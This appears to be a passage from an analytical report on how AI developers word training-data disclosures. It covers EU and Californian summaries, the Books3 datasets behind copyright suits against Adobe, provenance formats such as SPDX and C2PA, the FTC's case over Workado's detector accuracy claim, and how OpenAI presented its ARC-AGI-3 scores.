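*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026), by researchers at Mozilla and the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, is the most systematic check of the European summaries. It scores each part of a summary for clarity, completeness, consistency, correctness, accessibility and comprehension, then combines the scores into two grades from A+ to F, one for transparency and one for usefulness. The graders cannot see the training data, so a good grade, like a high score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, is not evidence that the entries are true.

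*How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026) first applied the method to five summaries. Only the summary for Microsoft's Phi failed, and the one for Apertus, an open Swiss model, got straight A's. The paper found no summary from OpenAI, Google or xAI in March 2026. The duty to publish one had applied for seven months by then, but the European Commission could not yet enforce it. OpenAI dated the first version of its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) 30 July, three days before enforcement began.

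The AI Accountability Lab published the next count in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) on 7 August. The lab found 39 summaries but graded 38, not the 39 given in the title. The average grade was about a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. The lab had trouble finding many of the summaries, although providers are supposed to publish them prominently and alongside the model.

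Some of the omissions it found are easy to confirm against the form. No provider had named the websites it crawled. Most reported using Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without saying which version. New versions come out regularly, so a website owner can't tell from the name alone whether the developer's copy included their pages.

By December the lab's running table, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 summaries, 64 of them graded, and another 46 models that the lab thought should have one. The summary for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. The one for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had a C and a D+, and the one for xAI's Grok 4.5 had two C's. One summary from the small French developer Pleias had an A+ on both measures.

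The figures for missing summaries are less certain than the grades. Models that share the same training content can share a summary, and the lab concedes that OpenAI might not owe a separate one for GPT-5.6 Sol if that model derives from GPT-5.6 Luna, which has one. The high marks for small developers show that the form is not too burdensome. They are weaker evidence that OpenAI could complete it without losing anything, since developers of open models have already decided to give away much of what OpenAI keeps secret.

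Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* reported that the Commission was questioning whether leading companies complied, before it had the power to act. The AI Accountability Lab, citing the news outlet Euractiv, says the AI Office is now investigating the summaries. Mätzler reports that the office has also opened a complaint tool and a whistleblower tool. The whistleblower tool may prove more useful for checking summaries, because an employee may know what a vague sentence leaves out. No company appears to have been fined over a summary so far.

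Many more companies now publish summaries, which suggests that the threat of a fine works, but the new documents are still mostly vague. Companies have also opposed requirements to be more specific. In December 2025 an OpenAI representative urged Californian legislators not to make developers disclose to copyright holders whether their works were in the training data, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Urges California Lawmakers To Drop Copyright Transparency* (2025). He pointed instead to the company's growing collaboration with rightsholders.

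### Sorting the sentences

A published summary usually mixes firm statements with several kinds of qualifier. The table sorts extracts from two of them. One is OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which follows the European form. The other is Anthropic's Californian document, as quoted by Goodwin and by the commentator Johnston, in *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?*

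| Kind of statement | OpenAI on GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic on its Claude models |
|---|---|---|
| Firm | "not a modification or a fine-tune of a prior model" | Aggregate consumer information "is not used to identify or target individual consumers" |
| Attribution | Uses a US government list as a signal of which sites infringe copyright | Some data "obtained from third-party providers", without naming them |
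| Ignorance | None | At most implied, by "to the extent such information is present" |
| Estimate | Crawled data from "Approximately March 2013 – May 2026" | "billions of tokens" |
| Scope | User data only from "individuals using products such as ChatGPT, and Codex" | Collection dates only for "current Claude models" |
| Vagueness | Measures against illegal content "may include automated filtering" | "may include material covered by third-party intellectual property rights" |

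Despite its low grade for usefulness, OpenAI's document makes several firm statements. It names its crawler, GPTBot, and three earlier OpenAI models that generated training data. It ticks the top size band for text, images, audio and video. But it is vague where a rightsholder would most want an answer. The form asks for a list of domains, but OpenAI gives types of site, such as "document-hosting and sharing services". The form also asks whether the provider has commercial licences from rightsholders, with boxes for "Yes" and "No". OpenAI added a third box, "Other (see below)", ticked it, and explained that its partnerships "may include" access to non-public content.

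OpenAI also applies its answers on the types and quantities of data to GPT-6 Astra "and all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle", so it was describing the training data of releases it had not yet made. The Commission allows one summary to cover several versions only if their content would be identical, and requires an update when further training changes the answers.

The estimates are more useful to a sceptical reader than "various periods" would have been, because the reader can compare them across the two documents. OpenAI's Californian document, *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*, gives "approximately 2018" as the start of the company's data collection. The European one gives a crawling period that begins in about March 2013, before OpenAI existed. There may be an innocent explanation, for example that the earlier date belongs to the oldest pages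 in a collection that somebody else had started. But the mismatch gives a regulator a specific question to ask, much as the two weights on Maersk's website did for Stournaras's accountant.

Anthropic's estimate of "billions of tokens" is almost certainly too low. Johnston thinks it understates the total by four to six orders of magnitude, and compares it with the 15 trillion tokens that Meta used for Llama 3 in 2024. Fifteen trillion is 15,000 billion, which supports the lower end of his range. Anthropic could correctly reply that trillions of tokens are also billions, but most readers would take "billions" to mean fewer than a trillion.

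Anthropic refers readers to each model's system card, a longer document about the model, for the dates when training data was collected. Johnston looked in the card for Claude Opus 4.7 and did not find the dates. A bill of lading marked "as per survey report" with no report attached has the same fault of referring readers to information they cannot find.

In its form for Grok 4.5, xAI answered the main tick-box questions firmly. Maynard reports in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* that xAI chose the largest size band for all four types of data, which for text means "More than 10 trillion tokens", and said it used all six kinds of source. Maynard also found that the bands often group very different models together, so xAI's choices revealed little. The AI Accountability Lab found that xAI's answer about measures against illegal content did not mention removing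 child sexual abuse material. Readers can detect this omission by comparing the answer with the question.

Johnston's main claim about Anthropic's document is that an AI model wrote it. He ran the text through Pangram, a commercial AI detector, which classified it as 100% AI-generated. Pangram claims to flag only one human-written document in 10,000 by mistake, and Johnston concluded that the chance of AI authorship was about 99.99%. Strictly, that doesn't follow, because the false-positive rate is the share of *human-written* documents that the detector flags. A reader who started with even odds of AI authorship would still end up close to his figure, provided that the claimed rate holds for legal boilerplate. Johnston records no reply from Anthropic. He also says the document may be the best of its kind and is certainly longer than OpenAI's or xAI's. More seriously, he suspects that nobody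 checked the text against the company's actual data, but a detector cannot show whether anyone did.

### "May include" and "not inspected"

If a developer writes that a dataset "may include personal data", an auditor could not prove the statement wrong, whether they found a million home addresses in it or none.

Suppose the developer writes "supplied by vendor X and not inspected". This wording gives no more information about what is in the dataset, but it makes two factual claims about the developer. An invoice from vendor Y would disprove the first, and a log of employees reviewing the files would disprove the second. Someone worried that their address is in the dataset also knows which company to ask. Like the carrier's "said to contain", the statement is honest only if the developer did not inspect the data.

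Developers have a reason to prefer "may include" to "not inspected", which is embarrassing and could help a plaintiff who alleges carelessness. But "may" is harder to defend when the developer knows the answer. OpenAI tells Californians that its data "may be protected by copyright". As Shen and colleagues point out, copyright attaches to a work from the moment somebody creates it, and the huge datasets behind generative models often contain copyrighted works. A company that trains on trillions of tokens, including general web content, is surely using some of them.

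Johnston makes a similar complaint about Anthropic, which faced a $1.5 billion settlement over its training data after a lawsuit exposed its downloading of pirated books. He argues that the Californian document should have included such data. The summary only has to cover the training data of released models, and downloading books does not prove that Anthropic used them to train one. However, Anthropic is in a position to know whether it did, and like the carrier of the rusty pipes, it chose wording, "may include", that does not tell readers.

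### Reasons for staying general

Developers most often object that fuller disclosure would reveal trade secrets. Choosing and cleaning data is expensive, and a competitor that knew how it was done could copy it cheaply. Goodwin calls the choice and processing of datasets the "secret recipe" of a model. The Commission accepted much of this argument when it designed the form. Providers do not have to disclose the proportions in which they mixed their sources, or name most of their private suppliers.

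Secrecy is a good reason to omit a fact, but it doesn't justify writing "may" about something the developer knows. A developer could write "we know which companies supplied this data and do not disclose their names", which would protect the secret without feigning uncertainty. But developers have an incentive to be vague, because openly declining to answer a legal question looks like a breach and a vague answer looks like compliance. Banking rules create the same incentive in shipping by favouring "may" over "is".

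Lawsuits give developers another reason to stay vague. Shen and colleagues argue that a developer may rationally prefer breaking AB 2013 to publishing information that a copyright or privacy plaintiff can use. At $2,500 per violation, penalties would match Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement only after 600,000 violations. The EU's fines are large enough to change that calculation for some companies, but only if the AI Office treats a vague answer as a failure to answer.

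The third defence is that the data is too large to describe precisely. No company could list every web page it used, and Goodwin notes that the licensing status of material from public sources is hard to verify. But neither law requires such a list. On the European form, providers list the top tenth of domains, which they can supply as a downloadable file. The file might run to millions of lines, but a website owner could search it in a few seconds.

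Developers could replace many of the remaining uses of "may" with estimates from random samples. In an invented example, a developer draws 10,000 documents at random from its training data and finds personal information in 400 of them. It could then publish an estimate of 4%, with a 95% margin of error of about 0.4 percentage points. The developer would need a reliable way to recognise personal information, and a sample might miss rare but serious material. But the developer would still have answered California's question, and a regulator could repeat the sampling.

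### xAI's lawsuit

In December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect, xAI sued California's Attorney General to block it. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the company's complaint as saying that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". xAI argues that the law takes its property without compensation, compels speech in violation of the First Amendment, and is too vague to follow.

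California replies that the summaries are factual product information, like other disclosures that governments require from sellers, and that they help people compare AI systems. It adds that xAI has not identified any trade secret that it would have to publish. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation, filed a brief in support of the law, arguing that AI companies control information that the public needs (Knight Institute, *xAI v. Bonta*, 2026).

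Popular AI reports that District Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI a preliminary injunction on 4 March 2026. On the early evidence, he treated the summaries as probably commercial speech, which the First Amendment protects less strongly, and found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard argument on 18 November. Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not ruled by 28 November, and xAI still has to publish in the meantime. The appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law for xAI while the case continues, so even a win for xAI would not settle the constitutional questions.

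The vagueness argument seems stronger than the one about trade secrets. The company has already posted a summary in California that names only broad groups of sources, and the state says the law requires only high-level descriptions, so it is hard to see which secret such a summary would reveal. But the statute does not specify how much detail is enough, so a developer cannot be sure that a summary acceptable this year will be acceptable next year. California could weaken the vagueness objection by publishing a form, as the Commission did, and a form would also make evasive answers easier to spot.

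### Disclosure without accountability

Shen and colleagues argue that better wording would not be enough. They identify three gaps between data-transparency laws and their goals. The first is that the laws often require the wrong information. For example, an artist may want to know whether a developer used a particular drawing. Even a perfect list of source categories would not tell the artist, and no current law requires developers to answer that question.

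The second gap is enforcement. Shen and colleagues compare AI summaries with American food labels, which inspired many of the proposals for AI. Regulators sampled food products in 1994 and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content, yet between 1998 and 2008 the Food and Drug Administration obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels. Training data is harder to check than vitamin content. A laboratory can test food directly, but a model can be trained on a text without ever reproducing it, so prompting the model does not reliably reveal its training data.

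The last gap is between publishing information and changing what companies do. Customers can punish a developer for using copyrighted data only if some competitor offers a good model without it. Companies may also respond to a disclosure law by declaring too much. Shen and colleagues note that when American food makers had to declare sesame as an allergen, more of them began listing it as an ingredient, because they were less likely to be penalized for over-reporting it than for leaving it out. Similarly, a developer that states everywhere that its data "may include personal information" cannot be caught omitting it.

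This is a strong case against relying on disclosure alone, but the wording still matters. Shen and colleagues want laws to support intermediaries, such as journalists and researchers, who can interpret the documents for everyone else. The AI Accountability Lab already does this work. Because the form asks for domain lists, the lab could show that OpenAI and others had left theirs out. But when Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a method to filter illegal content, the lab could only complain that readers still did not know whether Microsoft had used it.

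## Datasets received from others

A developer that downloads a dataset somebody else assembled is much like a carrier with a sealed container. The developer did not choose the documents, and most of what it knows about them comes from the supplier. Adobe was in this position when it trained SlimLM, a series of small language models that help people with documents on their phones. Several authors have sued, alleging that the dataset Adobe used contained pirated books carried over from earlier datasets.

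### From a pirate library to Adobe

Elizabeth Lyon, who writes guides for authors, filed the first suit in December 2025. She makes a single claim of direct copyright infringement, according to *Complaint in Lyon v. Adobe* (2025), from the litigation tracker Chat GPT Is Eating the World. Arthur Kleiner, who wrote a book about corporate change, sued in February 2026. His complaint, *Kleiner v Adobe* (2026), details the alleged chain.

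Shawn Presser made Books3, a dataset of about 196,640 books, from the contents of Bibliotik, a website that shares pirated books. Books3 appeared in October 2020, and the research group EleutherAI included it in a larger collection called the Pile. In April 2023 the company Together AI released RedPajama with a script that downloaded Books3 from Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets and models. Two months later the chip company Cerebras released SlimPajama, a version of RedPajama without the duplicates, and Adobe trained SlimLM on SlimPajama.

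| Link | Who has acknowledged it | What is still open |
|---|---|---|
| Bibliotik to Books3 | Presser, in public statements, and EleutherAI, in its paper on the Pile | Very little |
| Books3 to RedPajama | Together AI, in RedPajama's documentation | Whether all of Books3 went in |
| RedPajama to SlimPajama | Cerebras, when it released SlimPajama | Which books survived the cleaning |
| SlimPajama to SlimLM | Adobe, in its own research on SlimLM | Whether Adobe trained on the books as well as the rest |

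Kleiner quotes or cites the people who made each dataset, which is better evidence than many complaints include. But he writes in one passage that RedPajama contains Books3 "in its entirety" and in another that it contains only part of it.

Cerebras's breakdown of SlimPajama attributes 4.2% of its 627 billion tokens, or about 26 billion, to books. If all of those came from Books3, its 196,640 books would average about 134,000 tokens, or roughly 100,000 words, which is a normal length for a book. This is only a rough check, because some of the tokens come from out-of-copyright books. It suggests that most of Books3 remained in SlimPajama, but it can't show that Kleiner's book did.

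A third suit by authors, *Tanzer v Adobe Inc Complaint* (2026), repeats the allegation about Books3 and adds a weaker one, that Adobe and Nvidia must both have used pirate libraries such as Anna's Archive. It infers this from the companies' partnership and from the lack of any public record that either licensed millions of books. The plaintiffs make this allegation "upon information and belief", a hedge similar to "said to contain" that American lawyers use for claims the speaker believes but does not know first-hand.

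### Adobe's reply

News reports disagree about whether Adobe responded publicly to the first suit. ContentGrip's *Adobe hit with AI lawsuit over pirated book claims* reported that Adobe had made no statement. TechRadar's *Adobe faces class action lawsuit after allegedly misusing authors work* reported that Adobe denied the allegations and said it had trained SlimLM on SlimPajama, an open-source dataset from Cerebras. TechRadar may have taken the description of the training data from Adobe's research.

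Adobe has since filed an answer to Lyon's consolidated complaint. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Lyon v Adobe* says the answer contained "no surprises". The same judge is assigned to the Lyon and Kleiner cases. No court appears to have decided yet whether Adobe copied the books or whether any copying was lawful.

If TechRadar reports Adobe's reply accurately, Adobe said that Cerebras supplied the dataset and called it open-source. Both statements can be true whether or not the books in it were licensed. "Open-source" describes the terms on which Cerebras offered its work. Cerebras could offer its own cleaning and sorting on those terms, but not books that belonged to other people.

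Databricks and its subsidiary MosaicML, which face a similar suit over their own models, have been even more careful about their suppliers' descriptions. In their *Defendants' Answer to Second Amended Consolidated Complaint* (2026), they responded to a paragraph about EleutherAI's paper on the Pile by writing that "the document speaks for itself". American defendants routinely use this phrase, which lets them avoid adopting or denying the supplier's account.

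Authors have sued Apple for allegedly training on Books3 by way of RedPajama. Apple (2026) pleads fair use, the American rule that permits some copying without permission, and this defence does not depend on what Apple knew. Copyright differs here from the carriage of goods, because a company can infringe without knowing that it has copied anything protected. Saying "not inspected" could therefore keep Adobe's description of its data honest, but it would not defeat Lyon's claim. Knowledge mostly affects the damages. Bloomberg Law's *Adobe Hit With Copyright Suit Over Training AI on Pirated Books* (2026) reports that Kleiner alleges wilful infringement, for which a court can award up to $150,000 a work, five times the usual maximum.

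### What could a developer check?

The Hague Rules excuse a carrier from stating a figure that it had no reasonable means of checking. To look inside a container, a carrier has to break the seal, unload some of the goods and perhaps delay the ship. A developer that receives a dataset can search every document in it repeatedly without damaging anything.

Reading the documentation is the easiest check. Bloomberg Law's *Apple Hit With Copyright Class Action Over Pirated Books Dataset* (2025) reports that the plaintiffs allege RedPajama's host listed Books3 among its contents until April 2024. According to Kleiner, Hugging Face removed Books3 in October 2023 and left a notice that it was "no longer accessible due to reported copyright infringement", and a similar message was added to RedPajama's page. Anyone who traced SlimPajama back to RedPajama could have found this in a few minutes. If Adobe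 downloaded SlimPajama before October 2023, it would have missed the notice at first, but the Adobe research page that Kleiner cites is dated August 2025, almost two years after the notice appeared.

SlimPajama also has the equivalent of a packing list. Each record has a label for the part of RedPajama it came from, and one label is for books. A developer could count the books or leave them out with a few lines of code.

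A developer can also search for particular works. According to PayAuthors' *Anthropic says it halted a 2022 training run* (2026), Anthropic admitted in answering a suit by the author Daniel Gilbert that at least part of his book was in the files it had downloaded from pirate libraries in 2021 and 2022. Anthropic also says it halted a training run in 2022 to remove books from those libraries. If so, a developer can identify works in its data and remove them before the model is finished. It should search for distinctive sentences as well as the title, because a title alone may turn up only a review.

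Matching hashes is faster but easier to defeat. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file, and identical files always have the same hash. PayAuthors' *AI copyright news, graded by source* advertises a service that traces book files in pirate libraries this way. But if somebody extracts the text from an e-book or deletes a blank line, the hash changes completely. The text in Books3 had already been extracted from e-books, so its hashes would not match those of the originals. Programs that look for near-copies handle such changes better, and Cerebras had run one over all of RedPajama to find duplicates.

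Sampling works only if the developer draws the sample sensibly. Suppose a dataset of 500 million documents, nearly all of them short web pages, includes the 196,640 books. A random sample of 1,000 documents would contain none of the books about two times in three. But if books make up 4.2% of the text, 1,000 passages drawn at random from the text as a whole would include about 42 from books.

A developer should make more or fewer of these checks depending partly on what it has promised. SEIU Pension Plan Master Trust's *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint* (2026), a shareholder's suit against Adobe's directors and officers on the company's behalf, describes a code of conduct that requires employees to confirm that Adobe has the appropriate rights before they use or copy copyrighted materials, including books and databases. The trust alleges that the directors and officers knew about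 the pirated books and went ahead anyway. That is unproven, and the code does not show what they knew. But if the trust has described the code correctly, it is hard for Adobe to argue that nobody could reasonably expect it to check.

### Where the checking runs out

SlimPajama has roughly 470 billion words, which would take one person more than 15,000 years to read at 250 words a minute and 2,000 hours a year. A program that reads 500 megabytes a second could search the same text in under an hour and a half. A developer that writes "we could not inspect the data" is therefore right only if "inspect" means having a person read all of it.

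The program finds only what somebody tells it to look for, though. It can find Kleiner's book because Kleiner has said which book it is, but it would have more trouble finding an unpublished manuscript or the private letters of someone nobody has heard of. Many questions also can't be answered from the dataset. The text of a novel doesn't show whether the supplier had a licence for it, so the developer has to ask the supplier or the rightsholder.

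"We have not inspected this dataset" is therefore a weaker excuse for a developer than for a carrier. It is most convincing for facts that a quick search could not settle, and least convincing for facts stated on the dataset's own web page.

### Missing and mistaken licences

But dataset pages are not always reliable. In 2023 the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of lawyers and machine-learning researchers, traced the origins and licences of more than 1,800 text datasets. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Longpre, Mahari et al.) reported that popular hosting sites omitted the licence for more than 70% of the datasets and that more than half of the licences listed were wrong. The listed licence was often more permissive than the one the dataset's creator had chosen. The researchers reduced the share without a licence to about 30% by checking the original papers and repositories.

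That last figure matters most for deciding what counts as reasonable checking, because a patient person could find the answer for many of these datasets. Most of the datasets were for fine-tuning, though, and much smaller than SlimPajama, so the percentages may not hold for the huge collections that developers use for pre-training.

The initiative's 2024 follow-up, *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech and Video*, covered nearly 4,000 datasets. Fewer than a third had restrictive licences, but more than 80% of the content in the datasets came from sources that restricted commercial use. As with SlimPajama, a dataset's licence was often less restrictive than the terms of its sources.

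Researchers at LG measured the same problem in *Do Not Trust Licenses You See* (2025). They built an AI system to trace datasets back through their components and read the licence at each stage. Of 2,852 datasets whose own licences seemed to allow commercial use, only 605, or 21%, still did once the system accounted for their components. Lawyers would dispute some of those classifications, since it is often unclear whether a restriction on a source binds someone who trains on a dataset derived from it. But even if a large share of the classifications were wrong, many developers would still be relying on permission that their supplier could not give.

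### Formats that record who vouches

Software engineers have a standard way to write "I am not telling you". SPDX, a format that the Linux Foundation maintains, is for inventories of the components in a piece of software. For each component, it has one field for the licence its authors declared and another for the licence that the person compiling the inventory concluded actually applies. Either field can contain the value NOASSERTION, which has three permitted meanings:

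- the compiler tried to find out and could not reach a reasonable conclusion;
- the compiler did not try;
- the compiler chose to provide no information, and the reader should infer nothing from that.

A separate value, NONE, means that the compiler looked and concluded that there was no licence. SPDX therefore distinguishes having no licence from making no statement about one, a distinction that "may include" blurs. Version 3.0, released in 2024, extended the format to datasets. A developer can state whether a dataset contains sensitive personal information by answering yes, no or no assertion, but not "may".

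NOASSERTION is weak because its third meaning lets a compiler that knows the answer use the same word as one that searched and failed to find it. American law would not protect a carrier that hedged about something it knew. The SPDX specification recommends, but does not require, a written explanation beside a NOASSERTION in the concluded licence field.

C2PA, a standard for attaching signed records of origin to photographs, video and other media, makes attribution clearer by dividing the statements in each record, called assertions, into two lists. "Created" assertions are the signer's own, such as a camera's record that it took the picture. "Gathered" assertions come from elsewhere, such as a caption that the photographer typed. The signature covers both lists, so changes to either can be detected, but the signer vouches only for the created assertions.

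Maersk's receipt for the tuna had the same structure. The carrier's own "1 container" was a created assertion, and the shipper's 206 loins were a gathered one. The signature on a C2PA record proves that the gathered statement was there when the signer signed, but not that it is true. A website that displays created and gathered assertions under one tick will mislead people, just as a figure does when it is copied without its hedge. Developers could divide their statements about datasets in the same way, with or without the signed attestations of training runs that some researchers propose.

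### A record for one dataset

The following record combines the two ideas. The dataset, supplier and results are invented.

| Field | Entry | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|
| Copy received | OpenShelf 2.1, 40 billion tokens, downloaded on 3 March 2026, with the hash of each file | Developer |
| Supplier | Northfield Data | Developer |
| Supplier's claim | Every book is out of copyright or licensed | Northfield only |
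| Earlier sources | Two named public collections and one unnamed private one | Northfield only |
| Checks made | Read the documentation of both public collections; searched for sentences from 5,000 English books still in copyright and found 12 of the books | Developer |
| Checks not made | Did not search for books in other languages; did not ask to see any licences | Developer |
| Licence for the whole dataset | No assertion: tried, could not determine | Nobody |

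The record would take perhaps a day to produce, mostly for the search. An author who writes in Spanish could learn from it that nobody has looked for her books. An auditor could test several of its statements against the developer's logs, which should include the search and its 12 results.

Those 12 results do not disprove Northfield's claim, since Northfield may have licensed all 12 books. But if the developer chose the 5,000 at random from a million books in copyright, it should expect about 2,400 of the million to be in the dataset. It now has a good reason to ask for the licences. If it deletes the 12 books and keeps repeating Northfield's claim, it will be in a worse position than Maersk was over the copper, because the people who wrote the record had seen the contrary evidence.

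### The trouble with a free option

One objection is that everyone will choose "no assertion" if it carries no penalty. Software tools already fill in NOASSERTION automatically when they find no licence, and a value that appears everywhere is as uninformative as a rust clause printed on every bill of lading for steel. Developers may also have a reason not to look, since a search that finds pirated books creates evidence for a plaintiff who alleges wilful copying. A format that allows "did not try" as a complete answer could make not looking respectable.

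The objection is right about incentives, but an empty field is still more useful than a vague sentence, because people can count empty fields. The Data Provenance Initiative could report that 70% of licences were missing only because hosting sites had a place for the licence. Nobody can calculate that kind of percentage from "our data may include copyrighted material". Suppose a developer uses 200 outside datasets and enters "no assertion" for the licences of 150. A customer can compare that with a competitor's 40, and a journalist can ask next year whether the number has fallen.

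The count has to be by tokens as well as by dataset. Otherwise a developer could fully document 199 small datasets, leave a very large one undocumented, and still score 99.5%.

Counting will change little unless somebody acts on the result. Under the EU's compute rules, for example, a company that does not know how much compute went into a model it modifies normally has to work within a lower limit. A large customer could similarly refuse models with more than a certain share of unexamined data, or demand a bigger indemnity for them. SPDX's three meanings would also need separate codes, so that a developer that searched and failed gets more credit than one that never looked. A developer that knows the answer but prefers not to give it would then have to either choose the code for withholding it or lie.

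## Capability claims: the Workado detector and a 100% test score

Workado, an Arizona company that sold a tool for detecting AI-written text, also used technology built by others. It advertised the tool as 98% accurate. In 2025 it settled a case with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, which alleged that the company lacked adequate evidence for that figure.

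### The detector from Norway

According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Workado claimed on its website until June 2024 that its detector "can predict with 98.3% accuracy" whether a person or an AI had written a text. It also said it had trained the detector on blog posts, essays and Wikipedia entries. For about a year, unlimited use cost $49 a month.

Students in Norway built the model behind Workado's detector for an undergraduate thesis and posted it on Hugging Face as RoBERTa-academic-detector. They trained it only on abstracts of research papers, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Workado promoted it to marketers, and also for detecting text from Claude, Bard and GPT-4.

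In the students' published tests, the model's best accuracy on non-academic text, a mixture of human and AI writing, was 74.5%, and it recognised only 53.2% of the AI-written pieces. The FTC alleged that Workado took its 98.3% figure from the results for academic text and ran no tests of its own.

Workado had not developed the model, so it could honestly have hedged as a carrier does, by writing "the model's developers report 98.3% accuracy on academic abstracts". That wording names the source and limits the scope. It would also have given a marketer very little reason to pay $49 a month, which may be why Workado vouched for the number itself.

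### How accurate was it really?

Later descriptions of the FTC's own figure left out its scope. In its complaint, the FTC said that the model detected 53.2% of non-academic AI text. In its press release, the FTC called 53% the "accuracy rate on general-purpose content", and an official compared the product to a coin toss. EPIC (2025), a privacy group that supported the case, wrote that the service was "only 53% accurate".

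Accuracy also counts correct answers on human writing. If half the test texts were human-written and both figures came from the same test, the model must have judged about 96% of the human texts correctly, because the average of 53.2% and 95.8% is 74.5%. At that rate it would mislabel about one human text in 25 as AI-written, while a coin toss would mislabel half. The detector was poor, because it missed nearly half of the AI-written texts, but it was much better than a coin toss.

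The FTC does explain in its complaint why the 53% figure matters to a marketer who wants to know whether AI-written copy will be caught. A student accused of cheating would care more about how often the detector labels human writing as AI-generated.

### Evidence before the claim

The complaint charged that the 98% claim was false or misleading, or that Workado had not substantiated it before publishing it. On the second charge, the FTC can win without proving a claim false if it shows that the company lacked a reasonable basis when it made the claim. The agency established this rule in a 1972 case about a sunburn treatment, reasoning that a company making an objective claim about its product also implies that it has grounds for the claim.

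The amount of evidence a company needs depends on factors including the kind of claim, the harm if it is wrong, the cost of testing and what experts in the field would expect. A company that writes "tests show" must have at least the tests it mentions.

Suppose two companies guess that their detectors are 98% accurate, and later testing proves one of them right. Both broke the rule, since neither had evidence when it published the number. A company that publishes an unhedged figure is therefore making a claim about what it knows as well as about its product, whereas a speaker who uses "said to contain" is disclaiming knowledge.

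The FTC's *Decision and Order*, issued in August 2025, requires Workado to have evidence for a claim about a detector when it first makes the claim and each time it repeats it. The repeated requirement suits AI products well because a detector tested on last year's chatbots may do worse on this year's. Workado must keep its test data, records of how it separated training and test material, and its reasons for thinking the test resembles what customers will do. It must also keep any evidence that contradicts its claims. Under a similar order, a company in Maersk's position, with the contrary weights on a different screen, would at least have had to preserve them.

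Workado neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The order contains no fine, though each later violation could cost up to $53,088. The complaint's only count concerned accuracy, although the agency also described the claim about training data.

Customers can't see most of this evidence. EPIC and another group asked the FTC to require independent testing, but the agency declined, saying the order already offered enough protection. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) described a requirement that Workado post a statement of the supporting evidence on its website within a day of making a claim. The final order doesn't include this requirement, although one of its definitions still refers to a provision for a public statement. The order makes Workado keep evidence that the FTC can demand, so customers have to rely on the FTC to request it.

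### Can a disclaimer cure a headline?

A qualifier usually can't correct a false headline. The FTC judges an advertisement by the overall impression it makes on a reasonable consumer, and its 1983 policy statement on deception warns that accurate text further down may not remedy a false headline because people may read only the headline. A qualifier can narrow a claim that has more than one reasonable meaning if readers will notice and understand it, but it can't reverse the claim's plain meaning.

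The Workado case did not test this principle, because the quoted advertisements contained nothing a lawyer would call a disclaimer. The closest was a boast that the detector was so good that it would "even flag human-written text as AI if it sounds robotic". The headline "98% accurate on academic abstracts" would have been true, but by this principle "98% accurate" with a footnote about abstracts would still have misled a marketer deciding whether to subscribe. The English judge in *The Saga Explorer* reasoned similarly when he refused to let a printed clause deprive the words "good order" of meaning.

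A headline is harder to judge when it is true and well supported but means something different once the reader learns how the company got the number.

### A perfect score and a lower one

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so players must work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, scores models by comparing the number of actions they need with the number humans needed. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the model scored 70.3% on the standard setup.

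The difference comes from the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. With the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes down. ARC Prize's "provider adapter" harness uses features designed by the model's developer. For OpenAI's models, it also preserves hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long games so that the model can reuse its earlier work.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
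|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |

The first row comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and the rest mostly from Faisal. The 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, a table of scores for many models. That figure is presumably an adapter score, since it is far above the standard score.

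GPT-6.2 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.2 by about two points with adapters but trails it by about 11 on the standard harness. Both sets of scores are true, but a customer choosing between the models would reach opposite conclusions depending on which set they used.

### How OpenAI and others worded it

The gap was already public in September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* said in its second paragraph that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". In a footnote to a table much further down, OpenAI explained that it had used its own harness, which "changes two settings to better match real-world performance", and that the changes did not specifically target this test. The footnote did not give the 62.7%.

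The table is more of a problem than the sentence. It puts Astra's 99.9% in a row with 7.8% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, both from the standard harness. Five weeks earlier, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI had argued that the standard harness held GPT-5.6 Sol back. On the public games, the two settings raised that model's score from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI therefore knew that the figures in the row were not comparable, but the footnote mentions only how it ran Astra.

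A row with 62.7%, 7.8% and 30.2% would still have shown Astra scoring eight times as high as its predecessor and more than twice as high as Claude Opus 5. Printing it would hardly have weakened OpenAI's claim.

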